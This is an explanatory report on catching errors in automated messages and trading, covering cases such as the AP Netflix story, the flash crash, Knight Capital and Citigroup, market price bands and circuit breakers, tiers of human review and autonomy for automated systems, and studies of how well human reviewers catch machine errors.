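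In July 2015, an automated AP story wrongly reported that Netflix's share price had fallen 71% since the start of the year. The price had roughly doubled, but Netflix had just split each share into seven, and the software did not adjust for the split. Doubling the price and dividing it by seven gives about 0.29 of the original, which looks like a 71% fall. A simple rule that held any story reporting a change of more than 50% would have sent this one to an editor.

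There doesn't seem to be an independent figure for how often these stories are wrong. If 1% contained an error, the AP would publish about 40 wrong stories a quarter. Reviewing all 4,000 for two minutes each would take 133 hours, mostly in the few weeks when companies report. The stories can wait for review, since they are already hours behind, but it would take less time to use rules to pick out the unusual ones, as laboratories do. Reuters has chosen fuller review for a similar product, its AI-written Super Summaries. These have added more than 3,600 companies to its earnings coverage, according to Ramachandran in *The tools that keep Reuters journalists*, and LSEG promises in *Reuters Super Summaries* that journalists oversee every summary before publication.

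### Checks that fit inside a minute

Software can run several useful checks on an urgent headline faster than a journalist can read the first paragraph. The table applies four checks to the false stories described above.

| Check | Time needed | Vinci release | AP tweet | Tariff pause | Tanker post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it come from the organisation's known address or account? | Under a second | Stops it | Misses it | Stops it | Misses it |
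| Does the organisation concerned carry it on its own site or news service? | Seconds | Stops it | Probably stops it | Stops it | Probably stops it |
| Does it fit what is already known? | Seconds | Raises doubts | Raises doubts | Misses it | Raises doubts |
| Does the organisation confirm it when asked? | Usually minutes | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |

The sender check needs a list of each company's real addresses, because a digital signature on an email can prove only which domain sent it. A forger can register a domain that resembles Vinci's and sign the email correctly. The website check delays true news if a company emails its release before posting it, so an agency would have to agree with companies that they publish in both places at once.

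Plausibility limits work best on numbers. Software can compare a reported profit with last year's figure and analysts' forecasts, much as a laboratory compares a patient's result with the previous one. But traders pay most for surprising headlines, which are the ones that fail this test.

Holding surprising headlines for a person to check can still be worthwhile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a one-minute human check catches 90% of forgeries and costs 2, that the delay halves a true headline's value, and that a forged headline does 5,000 of harm. For routine headlines worth 100 each, of which one in 10,000 is forged, the check prevents an average of 0.45 of harm per headline and costs about 52. For shocking headlines worth 500 each, of which one in ten is forged, it prevents an average of 450 and costs 227. The agency should therefore publish routine headlines once they pass the software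 checks, and have a journalist check the shocking ones first.

Some true stories would still fail every quick check. A whistleblower's email about a real fraud comes from an unknown address, and the company won't mention the fraud on its website. A journalist needs hours or days to confirm a story like that, so a speed desk is the wrong place to do it.

Trading firms can also protect themselves without relying on the exchanges' automatic trading halts. When an alarming headline arrives from a single source, a firm's program can cancel its open orders and wait for confirmation instead of selling. The firm may miss a profitable trade if the headline is true, but it avoids selling on a false one at a price like Vinci's low that afternoon.

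## What can an automatic stop do after a mistake is out?

Trading programs send orders too fast for anyone to approve each one, so people set limits in advance and machines enforce them. Before an order leaves a firm, software checks its price and size. Exchanges block trades at prices too far from a share's recent price, and a circuit breaker pauses trading across the whole market if the market falls far enough. A firm can use a kill switch to shut down a faulty program and cancel its unfilled orders. As a last resort, an exchange can cancel trades made at obviously wrong prices (called "clearly erroneous" trades).

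### The flash crash

At its lowest point on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of 30 large US companies was about 9% below the previous day's close. More than half of that fall took only a few minutes, and prices recovered much of it almost as quickly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the US futures regulator jointly found that a large investor had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other programs began passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the first program sold faster.

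At 2:45 p.m. an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in these futures for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the futures price began to recover. Most individual shares had no such rule, and some traded for a cent and others for $100,000. The market-wide circuit breaker didn't trigger because, according to the SEC, it then required the Dow to fall at least 10%.

Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, all at prices at least 60% away from those just before the crash. Investors who had sold at a 55% loss got nothing back. Cancelling trades can also hurt people who were helping the market recover. Suppose a trader buys a $30 share for $10 and resells it for $25. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the trader has to buy another share for $30 to deliver to the buyer, and loses $5 instead of making $15. Traders who expect this may stop buying in a crash,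 when buyers are already scarce, so it is better to block trades at extreme prices than to cancel them afterward.

### How a price band works

Since April 2013, price bands have stopped individual US shares from trading too far above or below their recent average price. The exchanges run the bands under a joint plan called Limit Up-Limit Down. The Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Fifth Amendment* (2013) names the crash of 6 May 2010 as the kind of event the bands are meant to address. Software sets the bands around a reference price for each share, which is the average price of its trades over the past five minutes.

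| Previous closing price | S&P 500 and Russell 1000 companies, and selected funds | Most other shares and funds |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less |

The bands apply from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. In the last 25 minutes they double for everything except the 10% group.

The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the example of a large company's share with a reference price of $25. The price band is 5% either way, or $23.75 to $26.25. If a faulty program floods the market with sell orders, it can push the price down to $23.75 but no further. Once the lowest asking price reaches that limit, a 15-second countdown begins. Trading continues if buyers take all the shares offered at the limit, or the sellers withdraw them, within that time. Otherwise the exchange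 pauses trading in the share for five minutes and can extend the pause by another five (LULD Operating Committee, 2026).

In 2025 there were 97,195 of these countdowns and 10,763 pauses, so about 89% of countdowns ended without a pause. The counts don't separate pauses that stopped a mistake from those that interrupted a reasonable reaction to news.

The bands stop sudden moves, but not slow ones. The software updates the reference price when the five-minute average has moved by at least 1%, and no more than once every 30 seconds. Suppose the $25 share falls steadily by 25 cents a minute, with trades spread evenly over time. The average lags the price by about two and a half minutes, or 63 cents, and the 1% rule can widen that gap by as much as 25 cents. The share therefore stays within about 88 cents of its reference price, inside the band, and could lose a fifth of its value in 20 minutes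 without a pause, which is reasonable because buyers have had that long to notice.

Countdowns depend on the prices people offer, not on completed trades, so a pause can begin when there is no trading to stop. In the first three months, one exchange had 32 pauses, all in ten thinly traded funds. Some of these funds had not traded at all on the day they were paused.

US exchanges are due to start trading overnight late on 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets wider price bands between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. The lower limit is 20% below the official close or the last trade as of 7:45 p.m., whichever is lower, and the upper limit is 20% above whichever is higher. A share that closed at $25 and last traded at $26 could move between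 $20 and $31.20. Exchange staff decide whether to halt a share that reaches a band, rather than the halt being automatic. A halted share stays closed until the overnight session ends, when there are likely to be more buyers and sellers. Nasdaq also applies its rules on clearly erroneous trades to its night session, according to *SEC Approves Nasdaq Rule Change to Extend Trading*.

### Halting the whole market

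Market-wide circuit breakers compare the S&P 500 with its previous close. A 7% or 13% fall before 3:25 p.m. stops all US share trading for 15 minutes. A 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day.

Price bands and market-wide halts respond to prices, so they can't detect a program that trades millions of unwanted shares at ordinary prices. The firm that runs the program has to detect the error itself.

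### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker responsible for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its software bought and sold shares that no customer had ordered for 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how it happened.

Knight used a program called a router, which took a customer's order and sent smaller orders to exchanges until it had bought or sold the right number of shares. The router still contained old code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded so that it would stop at the right number. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete.

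In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg, which would have been harmless if Knight had deleted the old code everywhere. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one server. Nobody checked the technician's work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

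On the morning of 1 August, Knight received some orders for pre-market trading. From about 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent staff emails about them that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30, so Knight had almost an hour and a half to find the fault. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages when they arrived. Nobody acted on them, or used them to diagnose the problem after the market opened.

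Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and sent orders without stopping. The router made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks in response to 212 customer orders, or roughly 19,000 trades per order.

Senior staff saw large positions building up in an account but couldn't quickly tell where they came from, because the account mixed positions from several sources, including trades the system couldn't match to a customer's order. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

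Knight's engineers tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers started running Power Peg too. By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for each minute of trading.

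The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. At the same ratio of losses to positions, stopping there would have cost about $140,000. Knight could also have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The router should never buy 501 shares for a customer who ordered 500, and an automatic check can enforce that rule whatever the cause of the error.

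A pre-release review of the software, rather than of the orders, would also have helped. The SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed the missed server. This is a better use of a second person than having two officers in Hawaii listen to the same phone call, because the second technician would have checked the servers directly and had days to do it.

Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate prices in the real market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could send bad orders, much as Japan's weather agency repaired one cause of false earthquake warnings at a time.

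Price bands, which were not yet in force, would have stopped only part of the damage. Knight's trades contributed to price moves of more than 5% in only 75 of the 154 stocks, and some of those moves may have been too slow to trigger a pause. Cancelling trades afterwards did little for Knight either, because the New York Stock Exchange cancelled them in only six stocks, where prices had moved by at least 30%.

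### What the law requires

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5. The SEC adopted the rule in 2010 for brokers with direct access to exchanges. Their systems must block orders that would push a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block orders that look wrong because of their price or size, or because they duplicate others. Brokers must review these controls at least once a year, and their chief executives must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

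An executive's signature is weak evidence that the controls work. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate that referred only to "processes" for complying with the rule, and didn't notice that it didn't cover whether the controls themselves complied. In its own reviews, Knight had mostly listed its controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

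The EU's technical standard for algorithmic trading, RTS 6, is more specific. It requires firms to limit the price, value and volume of each order and the number of messages they send. They must also have a throttle, which disables a trading system after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee switches it back on. Such a throttle could have stopped Knight's router within seconds. Real-time alerts must reach staff within five seconds of the event, and a firm must be able to immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders at every exchange.

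This "kill functionality" applies only to unexecuted orders, so it would have left Knight with whatever shares it had already bought. The kill switch also shouldn't start selling those shares automatically, because a rush to sell can push prices down further. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) simulated a market with hundreds of AI trading agents and found that the agents no longer worsened a price drop if each one stopped trading after losing 3% of a full position. It concludes that a hard limit should stop an agent from trading rather than sell its holdings.

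Somebody also has to be willing to use the switch. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Without it, engineers may look for the fault first, because customers will complain if trading stops and the problem might take only a minute to fix. Knight was losing $10 million a minute, so its engineers should have stopped the router before looking for the fault. A firm can settle this in advance by letting any engineer stop the system without asking a manager, and by not punishing those who stop it unnecessarily.

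### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup had many of the controls that Knight lacked, but a trader could override some of them. On 2 May 2022 a trader at its London business meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but typed the figure into the wrong field and created a basket worth $444 billion.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority found that Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the order. The other $189 billion went to a program that was supposed to sell it in pieces over the rest of the day. The program sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order, about 15 minutes after submitting it. Several European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes.

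Before the order went through, a pop-up window showed the trader 711 warnings. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader could dismiss the window without reading the rest. Staff who monitored trading in real time also received alerts but escalated them too slowly. In 2024 the two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million and criticised the lack of a "hard block" that would have rejected the whole basket.

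Traders need to be able to override some limits because unusually large orders are sometimes genuine. But a firm also needs a higher limit that they can't override, because a limit low enough to catch small mistakes will often stop real orders, and traders will learn to dismiss it. Suppose a desk's genuine orders are usually below $100 million and have never exceeded $2 billion. The firm could ask for confirmation above $100 million and reject everything above $5 billion. The second limit would have rejected the Citigroup trader's mistaken order, and retyping it would have taken a few seconds.

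The confirmation should also make the trader look at the figure that matters. A single line showing the total value, which the trader had to retype, would probably have worked better than 711 warnings about individual shares. RTS 6 goes further by letting a firm override a blocked order only temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after its risk managers have verified the order and a designated person has authorised it.

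Selling the shares gradually also limited the damage, since less than 1% of the $189 billion had reached the market when the trader cancelled. If the program had tried to sell everything at once, the only protection would have been the price bands and trading halts of several European exchanges.

### When pauses caused more pauses

Automatic stops can interfere with one another. On 24 August 2015, US shares opened sharply lower after prices tumbled in China. SEC staff counted 1,278 price-band pauses in 471 shares and funds that day, compared with an average of 43 a day in 2025.

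Many of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Professional traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket. If the fund becomes too cheap, they buy it and sell the shares it holds. That morning many of those shares had not opened or were paused, so the traders could not work out what a fund was worth or protect themselves by selling the shares. They traded less, and some funds fell much further than the shares in their baskets.

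Pauses then slowed the recovery. Suppose a fund worth $50 has fallen to $30 and reopens there after a pause. With a 10% band, its price can rise only to $33, and if nobody will sell at that price, trading pauses again. The band is set around a reference price that follows recent trades, even when those trades were made in a panic. Exchanges later changed how shares reopen to give buyers and sellers more time to find a sensible price.

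### How an approaching halt can speed up selling

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 index of large companies halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended it for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index reached both limits, hitting the second about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it hit the second limit about two minutes after trading resumed, and the market closed for the day after less than 15 minutes of trading. The regulator suspended the system that evening and said the circuit breaker had caused a "magnet effect", in which investors sell faster as the index nears a limit.

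*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen, using a mathematical model of a market with two kinds of investor. Optimists think shares are worth more than pessimists do, and borrow money from the pessimists to buy them. While the market is open, optimists can keep their debts under control by selling a few shares whenever prices fall, but they can't do this during a halt.

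Suppose an investor has $40, borrows $60 and buys $100 of shares. If trading stops and the shares are worth 45% less when it resumes, the investor has $55 of shares and still owes $60. An investor who wants to rule out losing everything must therefore sell enough shares to pay off the loan before the halt begins.

In the model, optimists have repaid all their loans by the time the price reaches the limit. Pessimists have to buy the shares the optimists sell, and will pay only what they think the shares are worth. The price therefore falls further than the bad news alone would justify, and the effect grows as the price nears the limit. The circuit breaker makes prices more volatile and a halt more likely. It adds the most volatility when pessimists own little of the market's wealth, because prices then normally reflect the optimists' view and have further to fall when pessimists start setting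 them.

In the model, trading stays closed for the rest of the day, which is closer to China's 7% limit than to a 15-minute pause. China's limits were only two percentage points apart, so after the first halt, investors knew that a small further fall would stop them from selling until the next day. *Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets* (2026) describes a similar risk in markets for bets on events, where a halt at a known time can concentrate trading just before it.

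### Korea's two-stage brake

South Korea has a milder first step, called a sidecar. If an index of share futures stays down 5% or more for at least a minute, the exchange suspends program trading for five minutes but lets people keep trading. The exchange did this at about 10:55 a.m. on 29 July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *KRX activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp decline* (2026). By 12:31 p.m. the KOSPI, the country's main share index, was down more than 8%, and the exchange halted all trading in the index's shares for 20 minutes, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026).

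This sequence was common in 2026. *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) counts 43 KOSPI sidecars by the end of July, compared with 26 during the 2008 financial crisis, and reports that prices often kept falling until the full circuit breaker stopped them. In September, *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (Im, 2026) described growing doubts about whether sidecars work. On 6 November, the exchange used the full circuit breaker for the tenth time that year, three minutes into the day's trading (The Korea Herald, *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off*, 2026).

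The Korean record doesn't show whether sidecars make falls worse, because nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without them. On 29 July small investors were selling shares in large companies because they doubted that spending on AI would pay off. A sidecar pauses program trading for five minutes, so it didn't stop these investors from selling, and the pause was unlikely to change their minds about AI spending.

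### The evidence that halts help

US market-wide halts did better in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. On 9 March the S&P 500 fell 7% within five minutes of the opening, and trading stopped for 15 minutes (Morris, 2020, *Wall Street circuit breakers*). Falls of 7% led to three more 15-minute halts, on 12, 16 and 18 March. The index did not reach the 13% limit on any of these days. On 16 March it closed 12% down, close enough that a strong magnet effect could have pulled it to the limit.

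A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the four halts had calmed the market without causing harm. It recommended keeping the limits and the 15-minute pause. The group's members ran the system they were judging, and they could not see how those four days would have gone without halts. Still, trading resumed in an orderly way after each halt, unlike in China.

The evidence for price bands is also favourable. In a proposal the SEC published in 2026, the exchanges cite their own studies and others by SEC economists, which found that the bands reduced volatility during their trial period. The bands can be useful on average even though they failed badly on the morning of 24 August 2015, which fell within that period.

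Short pauses with widely spaced limits therefore seem worth having, but a limit that locks investors in for the day should be so far from normal prices that they rarely have to think about it. The evidence comes from only a few episodes, in countries that differ in many other ways. In March 2020, for example, the US central bank was also taking emergency measures to support the markets.

### What a halt depends on

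An automatic stop needs something to measure. Price bands use a share's price, and Knight could have used the number of shares leaving its router. A pause can give traders time to discover that a headline is false, but the exchange's software reacts only to the price and would have paused the share in the same way if the headline had been true.

The activity must also pass through a place where someone can stop it. Every order for a US share goes through a broker and then a trading venue that has to follow the price bands. But when a sidecar stops only program trading, everyone else can keep selling.

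Finally, stopping has to prevent further harm. Knight's losses grew every minute, and Citigroup's program still had more than $187 billion of shares to sell when the trader cancelled the order. Exchanges can also reverse some completed trades, because they have a record of who bought what from whom.

An automatic stop can do little about a message that people have already read. Hawaii's false missile alert contained no number that software could have recognised as too high. Once the alert reached people's phones, it couldn't be removed centrally, and most of the fear came as soon as people read it. The only way to correct it was to send a second message saying that no missile was coming.

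## How should depth of review depend on stakes and urgency?

High stakes are a reason to check a message more carefully, and urgency is a reason to check it less. Many messages are only serious or only urgent, such as a biopsy report, which can wait, or a football score, which harms almost nobody if it is wrong. Missile alerts and evacuation orders are both. Somebody who knows the probabilities and consequences can use the inequality that compares review with automatic release to decide a single case, but an organisation that sends hundreds of messages a day needs a rule set in advance for each kind of message.

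### Ghanem's five criteria

In July 2026 Ghanem proposed a rule of this kind for software security, where a machine might block a network address or install a fix. The rule uses five properties of the action. Three of them, consequence, reversibility and time-criticality, are close to the stakes, reversibility and urgency described earlier. The fourth is verifiability, which is whether anything independent of the machine, such as a fixed rule or a separate instrument, can check its output. The fifth is exposure to manipulation, which is whether an attacker can influence the information the machine relies on.

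Together they determine how much freedom the machine may have:

| Highest level allowed | What happens | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | The machine acts, and people find out later or not at all | Low consequence, quick automatic undo, an independent check, and inputs that are hard to manipulate | Removing duplicate security alerts |
| Bounded autonomy | The machine acts within an action envelope, and people can stop it and audit a sample | The action is reversible or independently checkable, and there is no time for a human review | Blocking a network address, with the block ending automatically |
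| Approved autonomy | The machine prepares the action and waits for a person's approval | High consequence or hard to undo, and enough time for a review | Adding AI-written code that controls who can log in |
| Advisory | The machine gives information, and a person decides and acts | No independent check, and either high consequence or inputs that are easy to manipulate | Interpreting odd behaviour in an industrial control system |

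An action that meets all but one of the conditions for full autonomy also gets bounded autonomy. People always decide whether to change the rules, accept a remaining risk or switch off a safeguard.

The rule works well for some messages. An earthquake alert gets bounded autonomy, because nobody has time to review it and taking cover needlessly is easily reversed. An evacuation order needs approval, because leaving home is disruptive and an official usually has time to read the order first.

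But the rule suits warnings less well than security, because "consequence" covers only the harm from acting wrongly. Failing to send a flood alert can kill far more people than sending a false one. Ghanem accepts that delay can justify more autonomy when it helps an attacker, but the conditions in the table don't account for the harm of sending no warning. They also leave each organisation to decide what counts as high or low. Ghanem presents the rule as a design argument and has not tested it on real decisions.

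### An older model of automation

Ghanem adapted these levels from earlier research. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Designers can set each stage separately, anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. One setting in between lets the machine act unless a person vetoes the action within a set time.

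Ghanem keeps only the parts of the framework that cover deciding and acting, and adds a fixed rule for choosing the level. That makes the framework easier to apply, but many of the worst errors in automated messages come from the information behind them, as at Carson City. An approver who sees only the finished message can't check how a machine gathered or analysed that information.

The veto setting is also useful for messages. In Texas, a dispatcher had to wait for a supervisor before warning people about the flood. If the message had been set to go out after two minutes unless the supervisor stopped it, it would have gone out even if the supervisor was asleep.

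### Setting an action envelope

Ghanem requires every action inside an action envelope to be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. Whether a message meets this requirement depends on what recipients do after reading it.

A county's limits on automated flood messages might let software send one of two prepared texts to the mapped flood zone when two river gauges pass a set level. The software could send at most one message an hour, and each would expire after two hours. A person would have to approve a different text, a larger area or another message within the hour.

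Ghanem argues that organisations should cope with more messages by widening the envelope of what can go out without review, and recording who approved the change, rather than by reviewing each message more quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine produces 1,000 items a day, of which 10 are wrong, and a reviewer has 10,000 seconds. A reviewer who spends 10 seconds on each item and catches a fifth of the errors stops 2 wrong items. If rules instead pick out 50 suspicious items that include 8 of the wrong ones, the reviewer can spend 200 seconds on each and, at a 90% catch rate, stop about 7.

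Reviewing 50 items chosen at random would catch far fewer errors. The sample would contain 0.5 wrong items on average, so the reviewer would find about 0.45 a day. Ghanem hypothesizes that sampled audits catch more errors than item-by-item approval when volume is high. In this example, that would be true only if finding one error often led staff to a fault that had caused many others.

### Five tiers of review

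The scheme below is original, though parts of it come from frameworks for AI agents. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) divides an agent's actions into those it may take alone, those it may only propose, and those it may never take. In the paper's example, a hospital's agent may read a patient's chart and draft discharge instructions for a clinician, but may never send them to the patient.

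*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes software that first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. This reduces "approval fatigue", in which people who get too many requests approve them by reflex. But human review doesn't work if the message will be useless before anyone reads it, so urgent warnings need another option.

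The tiers are:

- **Automatic release with audit.** Software sends the item, and people check a sample afterwards. This suits items that do little harm if wrong, or that have passed well-tested rules.
- **Automatic provisional message with a person watching.** Software sends a limited, unconfirmed message and calls someone who can confirm, correct or cancel it. This suits warnings where silence would probably do more harm than a false alert and a review would take too long.
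- **One approver.** A person compares the item with its source before it goes out. This works when there is time and the likely errors are ones that person can see.
- **Two people or two independent sources.** This suits serious items that could look right and still rest on a false source. Two people help only if they check different things or judge separately.
- **No release.** This is for messages that would do too much harm if false and that nobody can verify in time.

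| Item | Tier | Time available | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium result of 4.2 that passes every rule | Automatic release with audit | Up to an hour | A reviewer would usually see nothing that the rules had missed |
| Earthquake alert to phones | Provisional message | Seconds | Taking cover costs little, and the shaking would arrive before a review ended |
| River rising past its alarm level | Provisional message | Minutes to hours | Silence can kill, and moving upstairs costs little |
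| Potassium result of 7.4 with low calcium | One approver | 30 minutes | A technician can recognise contamination and ask for a new sample |
| Evacuation order for a district | One approver | Minutes to hours | Leaving is costly, and local staff may know which roads are open |
| Press release admitting fraud at a large company | Two sources | Seconds for traders | A forged release would match the headline perfectly |
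| Missile alert | Two sources | About 20 minutes | The likeliest error is in the message that reports the missile |
| Earthquake alert that would shut down a nuclear reactor | No release | Seconds | A false alert could cost more than $250 million |

The fraud headline and the earthquake alert both lose value within seconds, but the headline gets more review because a true headline would still have some value after a phone call to the company. An earthquake alert delayed that long would have none.

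The two earthquake entries could come from the same data, so an organisation should assign a tier to each combination of message and recipient. The nuclear plant could instead use instruments on its own site, which measure the shaking rather than predict it.

The placement of the river warning is the most debatable. Valencia's officials had hours to decide, so they would probably have put it under "one approver". But they spent those hours editing the text and watching another river, so it seems safer to have software send a limited warning and let officials add to it.

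### When stakes and urgency are both high

People can do most of the checking before the emergency, by approving maps of the danger zones along with the message templates described earlier. During the emergency, software can compare independent sources in about a second. For a flood, these might be a river gauge, a rain gauge on a different data link, and the number of emergency calls. The software should not require every source to agree, because a flood can wash away a gauge. One source could be enough for a mild warning and two for a stronger one.

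The message should contain only what the sources support, and the action it recommends should cause little disruption. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flood does 100 units of harm to a household. Going upstairs prevents 60 of those units but causes 1 unit of harm through disruption, while evacuating prevents all 100 but causes 20. Going upstairs is worthwhile once the chance of a flood passes 1.7%. Evacuating is worthwhile only above 20%, and is better than going upstairs only above 47.5%.

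That suggests sending two messages. Software could tell people to go upstairs at the first sign of danger, and an official could order an evacuation as the evidence grows. The official then has more time to think, because people already have some protection. This depends on there being a protective step that causes little disruption. Going upstairs is useless in a wildfire, so the first message might ask people to pack, fill the car and keep their phones on.

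Automatic messages should also expire, since long alert durations may have contributed to the repeated alerts in Los Angeles. A short expiry limits how long an error can spread, but people might take silence for an all-clear. Each message should therefore give the time of the next update, and the software should call a person if nobody has written the update by then.

A missile alert is harder because even a precautionary message frightens people. If an officer has to call the military back before sending anything, as suggested earlier for Hawaii, the agency should decide in advance what happens if nobody answers. It could wait two minutes and then send "Possible threat. Go indoors and wait for confirmation." If the first call were false, this message would still cause alarm, but less than one announcing an incoming missile.

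### Do approvers catch errors?

An approver who has stopped checking adds delay with little benefit. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of people who supervise machines and found that they become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention. According to Ghanem's summary of the review, this happens to experts as well as novices and persists despite training, but people become more vigilant when the machine's reliability varies. A duty officer who approves alerts while answering the phone is therefore likely to miss errors, and a reminder to be careful probably won't help much.

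People also tend to miss things they rarely see. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, asked people to find a letter E in images that imitated breast X-rays. One image in ten contained an E. People working alone found 40% of the Es. Pairs who inspected the same images without seeing each other's answers found 71% between them, slightly more than the 64% expected from two independent people with a 40% chance each. The pairs also raised more false alarms, averaging 3.0 per 320 images against 1.6 for people alone.

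In a second experiment, a second inspector helped even after seeing marks that supposedly came from the first. The marks were correct for three-quarters of the images and then stopped, as if a reliable colleague had tired. The second inspectors spent less time on each image than the first inspectors (7.0 seconds, compared with 8.9), but they still found about as many of the unmarked letters as people working alone, and the pairs found 67% between them.

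That may be too optimistic for a busy control room, where people have other work. In an earlier experiment that Cymek describes, people did several tasks at once, and the second checker checked much less after seeing a reliable partner's answers. In another, two people monitoring the same automated plant together did no more checking than one person alone.

One way to reduce over-reliance on AI is to have reviewers decide before they see its answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI software auditors, cites research on people that found this effect. An officer who issues alerts could see the gauge readings and a map, record whether to warn people and where, and only then see the software's draft. If the draft differed from the officer's decision, that would be a reason to look again.

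People who make their own judgement before seeing automated advice can still be misled by it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample and then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), a wrong AI estimate led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25%. In another 29, they corrected a mistake of their own. Time pressure did not change how often they followed wrong advice, but it made the resulting errors larger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Both groups judged first, and one group followed wrong advice 3.9% of the time and the other 9.0%. These figures don't show how much judging first helped, because they include no comparison with people who saw the advice from the start.

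AI advice can also make reviewers faster and more accurate. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that gave reviewers citations while they checked whether a court could rule against someone who had not answered a lawsuit. Their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and they needed over 25% less time. The citations probably helped because reviewers could look up the evidence. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

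Rejecting a message should also be as easy as approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI-suggested labels and corrected fewer wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. An approval screen with a one-click "send" and a long form for "reject" would have the same weakness.

### Measuring a reviewer with planted errors

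An organisation can plant errors, as described earlier, to find out whether its reviewers are checking. It should also count how many correct items each reviewer blocks, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

*EduPanel* (2026) reports a test of this kind, in which twelve experts rated teaching videos and then saw an AI's ratings, which included 26 planted errors. Although the experts had already made their own judgements, they objected to the planted errors only 44% of the time. They also objected to correct ratings 10% of the time. They noticed 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off, so a test with only large errors would have made them look better at catching mistakes.

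In the earlier headline example, where review reduces a headline's value by a tenth, a reviewer with those two rates would prevent 22 units of harm per headline but lose about 21 units of value, so the review would barely be worth doing. If the reviewer didn't mistakenly block 10% of true headlines, the loss would be only about 12 units.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. If a reviewer stops 15 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be between 51% and 91%. If the reviewer stops 75 of 100, the range narrows to 65–83%. A team can spread 100 planted errors over several months, which also shows whether vigilance is falling.

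Planted errors can improve vigilance as well as measure it. Airport scanners insert fake weapons into X-ray images so that screeners see threats more often. A laboratory or newsroom that plants errors for only one week may therefore overestimate its normal catch rate, so it should keep planting them. Ghanem advises changing the planted items regularly, because people can learn to recognise them.

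A planted error could get out. Hawaii's false missile alert began as a drill, and an agency that put fake alerts in its live system could cause another. Each planted item needs a hidden tag that makes the software block it after review, even if the reviewer approves it. If that block failed for a public alert, it could frighten a million people, so for public alerts it is safer to plant errors only in a copy of the system that has no connection to the public network.

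### Gaming, misjudgement and blame

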